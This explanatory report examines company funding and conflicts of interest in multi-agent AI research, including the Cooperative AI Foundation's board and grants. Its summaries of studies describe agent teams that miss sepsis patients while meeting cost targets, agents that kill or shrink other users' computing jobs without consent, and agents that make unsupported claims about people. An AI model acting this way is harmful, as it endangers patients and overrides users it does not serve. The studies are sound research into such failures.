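Anthropic's research on agent teams began with *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Five of the eight authors listed Anthropic as their affiliation, and the others were at the Constellation Institute and the MATS Program, which support AI safety researchers. Across 12 tasks, teams of agents achieved more than single agents but behaved less ethically.

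*Aligning AI Teams* investigated why. All four of its authors had worked on the earlier study, so it is a continuation rather than an independent check. Its first author, Siddarth Srinivasan, listed Anthropic as an affiliation in April and Harvard in November, and the Anthropic Fellows Program supported the later work. Someone who saw only the second paper might think he was less connected to Anthropic than he was.

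No program could meet both targets in the sepsis task, which were to catch 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost within $1,000 a patient. A program's results therefore show which target its builders put first. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The test includes 100 patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. To catch 95% of them, a program must treat at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445 a patient. To stay within $1,000, it can treat no more than 14, so it must miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

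| Model | Team's score on catching sepsis, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower |

A difference of 59 points is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. Teams with both changes did about as well as single agents.

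The researchers tested their explanation, diffusion of responsibility, by recording whether anyone in a team had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that were alike in those three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points. This correlation fits the explanation well, but some other factor could have caused both the behaviour and the scores. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recorded the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments. It had to support each judgment with a quotation from the transcript, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

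The models ranked differently on the second programming task, a news recommender with a limit on misinformation and a target for views. Teams of Mythos Preview agents scored only 3 points below a single agent, while the other four models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below. The three recorded behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Claude Opus 4.7. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis results well but only partly explains the other results.

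Anthropic sells software that runs teams of coding agents, so it can use the remedy directly. It also set part of the standard for judging the agents. In a third group of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests were sometimes unethical, and a Claude model graded the proposals on ethical dimensions taken from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have. This is a sensible way to check whether training carries over from one agent to a team, but it cannot show whether those values are the right ones.

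### Agents that work for different people

*Worse Together*, dated October 2026, gives each agent its own user, which is much closer to the multi-principal problem than *Aligning AI Teams*, where the agents shared one goal. It was written by two Anthropic fellows, Sahan Paliskara, who was an independent researcher, and Nattaput Namchittai, who was at Stanford. They thank an Anthropic employee for help with computing, and they tested two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba.

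Paliskara and colleagues built three other environments besides the shared computing budget. In one, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. An agent has to move a routine appointment to make room and rebook the displaced patient before the urgent patient's deadline. The relevant facts sometimes arrive in one call and sometimes over two to five, perhaps from different relatives. The table gives the percentage of urgent cases handled successfully.

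| Model | All facts in one call: single agent | All facts in one call: one agent per caller | Facts spread over calls: single agent | Facts spread over calls: one agent per caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

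The OpenAI models struggled mostly because information was scattered. When one call contained all the facts, their separate agents did nearly as well as a single agent. Claude Opus 5's separate agents did about equally badly whether or not one call contained all the facts. They often had the facts they needed but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. They succeeded in 81.0% of cases when they could not message one another, compared with 69.5% when they could.

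The researchers fixed most of this by telling each agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate with separate agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent without the instructions. But the same-day instruction comes close to telling the agents how the researchers will score them. Some of the original gap may reflect a different view of what a clinic should do for an urgent patient rather than a failure to coordinate.

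In a third environment, personal assistants arranged a shared food order or holiday booking, and one user had a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent serving the whole group met the request about twice as often as separate agents did. In at least 94% of completed orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request. But the message had reached its working context in only 47% to 67% of cases, because agents often placed the order before their messages arrived.

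To test this, the researchers reran the failures and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's agents then honoured the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% when the same failures were rerun with no change. Putting one agent in charge of checkout gave 47.4%, hardly better than rerunning with no change. A lead agent did help a great deal with the shared computing budget, and in groups of four and eight users the best version beat a single agent serving everyone.

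In the last environment, agents working for four programmers competed to get fixes into a software release before a deadline. Separate Opus 5 agents delivered 81% of the value of the best feasible plan, compared with 92% for a single agent. Telling the separate agents the release manager's priorities raised their result to about 97%, without a leader. A remedy that works in one shared setting may therefore have no effect in another, and outside the laboratory there may be nobody able to impose one.

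Few university groups could have afforded this work. Running 74 of the scenarios once with Opus 5 and messaging agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for model use. The researchers normally ran each scenario 20 times, so testing one model in one setup would use 68 billion tokens. At an assumed average of 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost $34,000, slightly more than the computing support for the entire Concordia contest. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release the scenarios as a benchmark, but the cost of running it will limit who can use it.

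### Have sponsors published findings that embarrass them?

Companies have worked with outside researchers to publish unfavorable findings about their own models, and Anthropic has done so most often. Shen and colleagues reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that groups of well-trained agents can behave badly. Srinivasan and colleagues reported the 59-point gap for a preview of what was then Anthropic's strongest model. Paliskara and colleagues found that Opus 5's agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of the shared orders and bookings. They reported this measure only for Anthropic's models.

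They also published comparisons that a rival could use in an advertisement. When separate agents had all of a patient's facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 71.1%, the lowest of the five models. A sponsor that allowed only general criticism of AI agents would probably have blocked publication of this result.

Another comparison in the same study favours Anthropic. With the shared computing budget, OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5's never did. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge whether the other user had consented and did not check its answers against human judgments. The difference is so large that only a badly biased judge could account for all of it. Still, having people judge a sample of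 the cases would have been an easy precaution in a study that Anthropic supported and that compares its models with competitors'.

The evidence from the other two companies is weaker. Google DeepMind staff helped publish the failures of Melting Pot's scoring and of Gemma 2, but Gemma 2 was a small, inexpensive model, and nobody would judge the company's best products by it. Microsoft researchers reported a bias in every model they tested, so the finding puts no company at a disadvantage.

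It also matters how much each result could have harmed the sponsor. The sepsis gap came with a remedy that Anthropic's customers can apply, and the disadvantage of Haiku users is a reason to buy Opus. The clinic results are more awkward, although better instructions largely fixed those problems too. In these projects, researchers found no serious flaw in a sponsor's current product that they didn't know how to reduce. Such a finding would be a harder test of a company's willingness to publish.

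Company staff were also close to nearly all of the work:

| Project | Company staff among the authors | Other company support |
|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot contest | 5 of 26 at Google DeepMind, 1 at Anthropic | Software and sponsorship from Google DeepMind |
| Concordia contest | 7 of the 18 main authors at Google DeepMind, 1 at Google Research | Software, model and sponsorship from Google and Google DeepMind |
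| *Magentic Marketplace* | 23 of 24 at Microsoft | Entirely a Microsoft project, apart from one adviser |
| *Project Deal* | 4 of 4 at Anthropic | Entirely an Anthropic project |
| *Aligning AI Teams* | 2 of 4 at Anthropic | Anthropic fellowship programme |
| *Worse Together* | 1 of 3 at Anthropic | Anthropic fellowships for the other two, and help with computing |

These are also only the projects that were published. If a company had stopped a study or persuaded its authors to drop a result, the published papers would look the same. They show that a sponsor can allow damaging results to be published, but not how often this happens. Each damaging finding about Anthropic's models also had at least one Anthropic employee among its authors, so the company had the chance to learn of it before the public did.

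## Who controls the organisations that award the money?

Five trustees control the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). Two of them work for Google DeepMind, and one works for Macroscopic Ventures, the nonprofit that supplies nearly all of CAIF's income. A former chief executive of Google co-founded Schmidt Sciences. ARIA is a public body that answers to ministers and Parliament. CAIF, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA are Google DeepMind's partners in the $10 million fund, which has no published rules on conflicts of interest.

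CAIF is the easiest of them to examine because charity law in England and Wales requires it to make its accounts and its trustees' names public.

### CAIF's board since 2021

| Trustee | Employer or post | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | Since June 2021; chair until 14 May 2025 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University | Since June 2021; chair from 15 May 2025 |
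| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Founding trustee; left after about November 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Founding trustee; resigned 1 March 2025 |
| Ruairí Donnelly | Not given in CAIF's accounts | Founding trustee; resigned 6 June 2025 |
| Audrey Tang | Cyber ambassador for Taiwan | Since 15 May 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Macroscopic Ventures | Since 6 June 2025 |
| Thore Graepel | Google DeepMind and University College London | Since 2 October 2025 |

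Records about Horvitz differ because they date from different times. Endole, a company-data site, still listed him as a director in about November 2025. The Charity Commission's current register, *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, lists five trustees, and Horvitz is not one of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's website lists the same five on a page that dates from after the joint fund closed to applications in August 2026.

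Once Dafoe had joined DeepMind, three of CAIF's five founding trustees worked for three competing AI companies. A trustee who wanted to favour one company would have needed support from a rival's employee or from the two trustees who did not work for AI companies. Company employees now hold two of the five seats, and both work for Google DeepMind. One of them, Dafoe, is its director of frontier safety and governance, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*.

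Amodei, who helped govern CAIF until March 2025, was also the chief executive of Anthropic, in which CAIF's main donor had invested. There is no public evidence that this affected a grant.

Macroscopic, the donor, now has an explicit link to the board, since Clifton is one of its grantmaking officers. This matters most when the two organisations negotiate. In 2023, CAIF received one instalment of a four-year commitment, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). If Macroscopic pays one instalment a year, the commitment ends by 2026. As a trustee, Clifton should want the best renewal CAIF can get, but his job as a grantmaker may require him to ask whether Macroscopic's money would do more good elsewhere.

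### A £300,000 proposal

Suppose the university team that studies purchasing agents asks CAIF itself for £300,000. Under CAIF's 2025 research call, the team first sends a budget and a pre-proposal of up to two pages. Staff and outside reviewers choose a few applicants to write full proposals. Those applicants receive detailed comments and may revise their plans.

A Grantmaking Committee, which includes outside advisers, then recommends approval or rejection. The trustees make the final decision because the team wants more than £50,000. CAIF's executive team would decide on a smaller grant.

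In 2023, the executive team of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) could approve grants of up to £200,000. By the time of its 2024 accounts, CAIF had lowered the limit for grants to £50,000 but left it at £200,000 for other spending. The team's £300,000 proposal would go to the trustees under either limit, but a grant of CAIF's median size, which it put at close to £150,000, would go to them only under the lower one. At recent exchange rates, five of the twelve grants CAIF had published by December 2024 were above £200,000, and eleven were above £50,000.

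The change gives the board, including members who work for companies, a vote on nearly every research grant. It also gives the trustees more chances to catch poor staff decisions. Which effect matters more depends on how often the board departs from the committee's recommendations, which CAIF does not publish.

Most applications fail long before a vote, so staff and reviewers do most of the selecting. The trustees have more influence through the strategy they set, which determines what the foundation invites people to study.

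Trustees may also read applications "if necessary". If the purchasing team planned to look for weaknesses in Google's agents, a trustee from Google DeepMind could learn about the test from the application before leaving the room for the vote. To prevent this, staff would have to withhold the application from that trustee before the meeting.

Some of these arrangements may have changed in recent months. According to the 2024 accounts, a managing director and a research director led CAIF jointly. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) reports that Brigit Goebelbecker, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, became its first chief executive in October 2026. The trustees may have given the new chief executive different spending powers.

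### What the law requires of a conflicted trustee

CAIF is a charitable company, so its trustees are also company directors. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to exercise independent judgment, to avoid conflicts between the charity's interests and their own interests or other duties, and to tell one another about any interest they have in a proposed transaction. Charity law also forbids trustees from receiving payment or any other significant benefit from the charity without legal authority, for example from its governing document or the Charity Commission.

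The Charity Commission's guidance distinguishes financial conflicts of interest from conflicts of loyalty. A trustee who stands to gain from a decision should normally leave the meeting and not vote. A trustee with nothing to gain may still owe loyalty to someone else, such as an employer or another charity. That trustee must declare the tie, and the other trustees then decide whether the trustee may take part, only listen, or must leave. They should record what they decided and why.

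Most of the ties on CAIF's board are conflicts of loyalty. If the purchasing team's study might embarrass Google, Dafoe and Graepel would have to declare their employment, but the other trustees could lawfully let them join the discussion. The same would be true of a decision to partner with Google DeepMind, as CAIF did for the joint fund. Both men were on the board when the fund opened in June 2026. CAIF has not said publicly whether they took part in the decision to partner, though few charities publish their board minutes.

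Withdrawals also change how many votes a proposal needs. If a simple majority is required, a proposal needs three votes when all five trustees are present. If Dafoe and Graepel withdraw, Hadfield, Clifton and Tang remain, and two votes are enough. If the proposal also came from an organisation close to Clifton, only Hadfield and Tang could vote, and both would have to agree. CAIF's governing document might not allow two trustees to decide.

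Clifton has such a tie as a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity that studies how to reduce worst-case risks from advanced AI. By 22 July 2025, about six weeks after he joined its board on 6 June, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had listed a £74,344 grant to the center for research on how AI agents might acquire goals such as spite. The grant was above £50,000, so CAIF's trustees had to decide on it, but CAIF did not give the date of approval. If the board approved the grant before Clifton joined, he had no vote. If it did so afterwards, the law gave the trustees a way to handle the conflict, and there is no sign that they failed to use it.

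CAIF has told the Charity Commission that it has a conflicts policy for trustees (*Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*). The register gives only the policy's title, so outsiders cannot see whether CAIF goes further than the law requires, for example by always excluding trustees from decisions about their employers.

CAIF had been slower to prepare its trustees. In its accounts for both 2023 and 2024, it reported that it had no process for inducting and training trustees, and promised to have one before new trustees started. Hadfield signed the 2024 accounts in July 2025, after Tang and Clifton had joined, so the wording may have been out of date by then.

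### What "no related-party transactions" covers

In its 2024 accounts, CAIF reported that it had made no related-party transactions and that it and its related parties owed each other no money. It also did not pay its trustees or cover their expenses. The auditors checked whether the list of related-party transactions was complete.

Under UK accounting rules, a charity's related parties include its trustees and senior managers, their close relatives, and organisations that any of these people control. They also include any organisation that controls the charity or has significant influence over it. The charity must report dealings with related parties in its accounts, even if no money changes hands. If CAIF had hired a trustee's consulting firm or rented an office from the research director's spouse, its accounts should have included this.

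The related-party category leaves out most of the ties that matter in this field. For example, Google DeepMind co-sponsored CAIF's Concordia contest while Dafoe, who works for the company, chaired CAIF's board. His job did not make the company a related party, because he does not control it. Sharing one trustee does not automatically make two charities related parties. The rules also normally don't cover a grant to an adviser's university, because an adviser is neither a trustee nor a senior manager.

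CAIF's 2024 accounts report Macroscopic's money but no related-party transactions, so CAIF evidently treated Macroscopic as unrelated that year also. This is consistent with the rules, under which funding most of a charity's work does not by itself make a donor a related party. Macroscopic's status is less clear now that one of its employees is a trustee. CAIF has since filed its 2025 accounts, according to a company-register listing, and they are the first to cover any of Clifton's or Graepel's time on the board.

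CAIF's statement therefore rules out some serious problems, such as undisclosed payments to trustees, but it is no evidence either way about whether a trustee's employer influenced a choice of topic or partner.

### Advisers who received grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lists seven advisers, including Joel Leibo and Natasha Jaques, who have posts at Google DeepMind, and Noam Brown, who is at OpenAI. Three of the seven have also led projects that CAIF funded, according to its list of awards.

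| Adviser | University in the grant | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 2021–2025 |
| Jakob Foerster | Oxford | £166,370 | 2021–2023 |
| Natasha Jaques, with Sergey Levine | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 |

These grants total about $1.16 million, almost a third of the money in the 17 grants that CAIF had published by July 2025. CAIF introduced official advisory roles in 2024, after all three grants had begun, which suggests that advisers did not steer the money to themselves. The new charity probably gave some of its first large grants to leading researchers in a small field, and later asked several such researchers for advice.

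CAIF has not published when each of its advisers joined. It had an informal circle of advisers before enlarging it around a retreat in July 2023, the same year Jaques's grant began. The grants to Conitzer and Jaques ran into 2025, so both probably advised CAIF while it was still paying for their research.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) awarded grants to Conitzer's and Foerster's laboratories before it had an open application process. Its *Announcements* introduced both grants on the same page that told other researchers CAIF could not yet accept applications. New charities often award their first grants this way because they have too few staff to run a competition. But other researchers could not compete for the money, and CAIF would find such an award harder to justify today.

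Advisers may still apply. In its 2025 call, CAIF promised that outside reviewers would play an important role in assessing applications from its advisers, affiliates and contractors. This is a sensible rule, but in a field this small, an outside reviewer may be an applicant's co-author or former student. CAIF doesn't tell applicants who the reviewers are, so an applicant cannot point out a tie that CAIF has missed.

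### Rules at comparable organisations

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, publishes a summary of its *Conflict of Interest Policy*. Everyone who investigates a grant keeps a list of relevant relationships and financial interests, including family, close friends, past employers, mentors and investments, and updates it at least once a year. After reviewing the list, the legal team can bring in an independent reviewer, remove the investigator from the case, or have the investigator inform whoever approves the grant.

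CAIF's position differs most on board seats. Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from joining the boards of organisations it funds, because board members owe those organisations loyalty and confidentiality. It suggests that staff attend as observers or send detailed feedback instead. By that standard, Macroscopic would need a good reason to have a grantmaking officer on CAIF's board. Its reason may be that a donor supplying almost all of a charity's money has a lot to lose from poor management. An observer could spot poor management as well as a trustee could, but could not vote to correct it.

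GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out a stricter rule on participation before it became an independent organisation. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest would have to recuse themselves from the decision, and those with a strong conflict would also have to withhold their opinions. This goes further than a ban on voting, which would still let the best-informed person in a small group determine the outcome by influencing the others.

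GovAI also declined donations from for-profit organisations, whereas CAIF has accepted Google DeepMind's sponsorship for its contests. But GovAI's founder, Dafoe, chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind, and he remains on its board today. GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles need careful attention.

Both policies are promises about behaviour, but neither organisation publishes how often people recuse themselves. A conflict-of-interest policy is more convincing when readers can check it against a list of recusals, even an anonymous one.

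### Schmidt Sciences and ARIA

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman. He left the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019 and stopped advising the company in 2020. Most of his fortune came from Google shares, and if he still has a large holding, he gains when Google does well. He also invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

Dafoe and Graepel have managers at Google DeepMind and could harm their careers by approving an embarrassing study, but nobody at Google can discipline Schmidt. He may have much more money at stake than they do, but a $1 million grant is very unlikely to move the share price of a company worth trillions of dollars. As a founder, he would more plausibly influence Schmidt Sciences through its general direction and choice of leaders. Schmidt Sciences has not published what part, if any, he plays in selecting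 individual projects.

Its fellowships also show how closely the field's funders overlap. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Jaques as a 2025 early-career fellow. She also advises CAIF and works at Google DeepMind. If she applied to the joint fund, three of its four partners would be judging someone they already knew well. If every partner with a connection to her had to withdraw, only ARIA would be left to decide.

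ARIA has the clearest public accountability of the three. Parliament created it through a 2022 Act, ministers appoint its chair, and the National Audit Office audits its accounts. But ministers do not choose its projects, and its programme directors have unusual freedom to back risky ideas. Parliament also left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists cannot use that Act to request the papers behind an award. ARIA is therefore more accountable for its overall performance than for any single grant. It has no AI product to sell, but its programme directors may have conflicts of interest, since they often come from the industries and research communities they fund.

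### Why have company staff on the board?

Company researchers know things that CAIF needs to know. Norman and Hammond, the foundation's two leaders, pointed out in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025) that Graepel had co-written both papers that launched the field. He had also worked on AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, and served on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies and other groups together. Someone who works at a leading laboratory can tell the other trustees that a proposed experiment will soon be obsolete or that a company has already tried it, whereas a university professor might not find out for a year.

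Board members who work at the leading laboratories also give CAIF access to them. CAIF wants its research to influence what the laboratories do, and a senior employee can find the right person to read a report or lend a model. Google DeepMind helped with CAIF's two large contests, but it is hard to tell how much of that help depended on board seats. The company might have helped anyway, because the contests also tested its software.

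The small size of the field makes strict separation difficult. CAIF's retreats for senior researchers had about 30 participants in 2023 and 38 in 2024. Not all the leading researchers attended, but even if the whole pool were five times as large, excluding everyone with a company post, a recent grant or a close collaborator among the applicants could leave very few qualified people. Several of the field's founders moved between universities and DeepMind, so a ban on current employees would not cover former employees who kept friends or shares there.

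These are good reasons for CAIF to listen to company experts, but weaker reasons to give them votes. An expert could explain the state of the technology as an adviser or observer and leave the decision to trustees without a commercial employer. CAIF can recruit such trustees, as it did with Hadfield and Tang. With one more, it could decide a Google-related case without its Google DeepMind members and still have three votes if Clifton also had to withdraw.

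Moving company experts off the board would also have drawbacks. Trustees are named on a public register and must by law put the charity first. Advisers do not have a trustee's legal duties, and the reviewers who help choose the shortlist are anonymous. A Google DeepMind researcher who gave up a trusteeship to become a reviewer would lose a vote but could still influence which proposals reached the board, and outsiders would no longer know the researcher was involved.

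## Does company funding change what researchers study and conclude?

In medicine, studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer are about a third more likely than other studies to reach favourable conclusions. Nobody appears to have made a comparable measurement for AI research. Several teams have counted financial ties between AI researchers and companies and found a great many, but a tie alone doesn't show that a researcher would have reached a different result without it.

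### Four routes of influence

Company money could affect the questions researchers ask, how they design their studies, how they interpret the results, and what they avoid saying for fear of losing funding, model access or a future job. Each of these effects would leave different evidence. The table uses the earlier example of an invented university team that studies whether purchasing agents pad their orders.

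| What money could affect | How it might happen to the purchasing team | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The team studies padding but never asks whether large firms' agents squeeze out small firms | Similar researchers with and without company money drift towards different topics |
| Design | It tests the sponsor's agent only in markets where padding rarely pays | The result changes when someone repeats the study with a neutral design |
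| Reading of results | It finds padding in 20% of orders and calls this rare | Readers who don't know the sponsor draw a different conclusion from the same data |
| Silence | It deletes a remark that the sponsor's agent padded most often | Early drafts, internal documents or anonymous interviews reveal the omission |

It is harder to know why researchers chose their topics than to count them. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of food industry-sponsored research projects, which found that about 40% concerned a lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health and 10% concerned highly processed food. Research on exercise is useful, but a food company that pays for a lot of it can draw attention away from its own products.

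A company can change what a field studies without asking anyone to change topic. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views and methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. For example, 100 researchers might each publish one paper a year, half of them on how people use a product and half on how the company designed it. If the company pays the first 50 enough to double their output, two thirds of all the papers will be about users, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything false.

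Researchers disagree about how often company ties skew academic agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides and points out that surveys and interviews can miss influences that researchers haven't noticed themselves. A funder could get better evidence by comparing the later research topics of applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. The joint fund's choices, such as its preference for strengthening A2A, cannot settle the question because the partners have not published who proposed them.

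A study's design can favour its sponsor even if the experiment contains no errors. According to a 2006 overview cited in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, most industry-funded drug trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, with another of its own drugs, or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be technically excellent without showing whether a competitor's drug works better.

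Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues compare two studies involving Meta that applied different standards to the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted p-values below 0.1. In a study of the 2020 US election, a team of Meta and outside researchers found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, so the team reported no significant effect. The effect would have been significant under the 0.1 threshold. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the correction is normal practice in a study with many outcomes and the two studies had different teams.

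Silence is the hardest of the four to detect. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* explains that researchers could examine how tobacco companies shaped science only because millions of pages of internal documents became public. US lawsuits in the 1990s forced their release. No such archive exists for grants from AI companies.

The public evidence about AI companies concerns employees more than grantees. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on its model's character. Before publishing a post about the move, he showed it to communications staff at Anthropic and at his previous employer, as he notes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Sharing a draft gives a company the chance to object, but Carlsmith does not report any changes and wrote that the views were his own. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from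 Anthropic with a public warning about the risks AI companies were taking. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Fear evidently does not silence everyone, but senior employees are hard to replace. A doctoral student who hopes to work at the company has more to lose, and any criticism the student withholds will not appear in the public evidence.

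### What sponsorship does in medicine

The strongest evidence from another field is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

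Lundh and colleagues reported most of their results as risk ratios. Here a risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of non-sponsored studies with it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean if 50 of every 100 non-sponsored studies had the feature.

| Feature | Papers combined | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Sponsored studies per 100, if 50 per 100 others |
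|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | About 64 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 67 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | About 69 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | About 42 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | About 63 |

The ratio for harms looks large but is uncertain, because it comes from only four papers. Its confidence interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so sponsored studies could be less favourable than others on harms or much more favourable. The ratio for agreement between results and conclusions is the most direct evidence that sponsors affect how researchers interpret their data, although it comes from only six papers. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for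 conclusions and very low for harms.

Poor technique does not explain the pattern. Sponsored studies more often kept patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment, and they did no worse on the other standard checks of study quality. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* suggests that the influence comes instead through how researchers frame the question, conduct the study in practice and report it.

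The ratios don't show whether sponsorship caused the difference, because companies might just pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of exactly the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. For example, the manufacturer Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival's drug, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. In trials with other funding, Effexor did better in one of three. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

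Oostrom found that visible differences in design explained little of the gap, since the sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar patients, doses and lengths. Including unpublished trials removed most of the gap. Sponsors had mostly run fair trials and then published the ones that went well. The gap was also smaller among trials that researchers had registered in advance, which makes an unpublished trial easier to notice.

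### Whether the pattern carries over to AI

Company funding could plausibly have a larger effect on results in AI than in medicine. A drug trial usually has a fixed protocol and a standard measure of success. A team testing AI agents can change the instructions, the number of agents or the scoring in an afternoon, run everything again and report only the version that worked. AI researchers rarely register their experiments in advance, so readers would not know about the other versions.

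A drug trial, however, tests a product that the sponsor wants to sell, so only a favorable result helps the sponsor. A company that funds research on how agents fail in groups can gain even when the research finds failures, especially if it also offers a remedy. AI experiments are also much cheaper to repeat. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage clinical trial at $35 million. Another laboratory can rerun a simulated market for a tiny fraction of that, if the code is public and the company still offers the same models.

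Some critics expect the bias to run the other way, with companies exaggerating the dangers of AI to advertise its power or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts without company jobs are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The survey is good evidence that company salaries are not the source of the worry, but weaker evidence about grants, because many academics without a company job have received company money.

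The medical evidence probably applies best to studies that compare a sponsor's model with competitors' models, as Paliskara and colleagues did in *Worse Together*. It applies less well to theoretical questions, such as how padding spreads through a large population of agents, because no company obviously benefits from a particular answer.

### Company ties in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known early count, covers 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding sources could be established, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, 19 of 33 had received direct funding, and 32 of 33 had some financial tie, which could be a grant, a student fellowship, an internship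 or a consulting job at any point in their career.

The figure of 32 in 33, or 97%, is uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the ties of another 16 professors who worked on ethics. The share would be 65% if none of the 16 had ties and 98% if all did. Among all the AI professors whose funding they could establish, 48 of 83, or 58%, had received direct company funding, the same share as among those who worked on ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that they could not prove that companies were trying to influence academics, and they did not compare the findings of professors with and without ties.

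Newer studies are much larger. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022, public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%, and the rest acknowledged no funding. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at researchers' employers instead of their funders. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 27.65% had at least one author at a company, and by 2024 the share was more than one in three. Fewer than 3% of the papers had only company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with academics. Bosten and Kleinberg count any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but say this does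 not make a paper biased.

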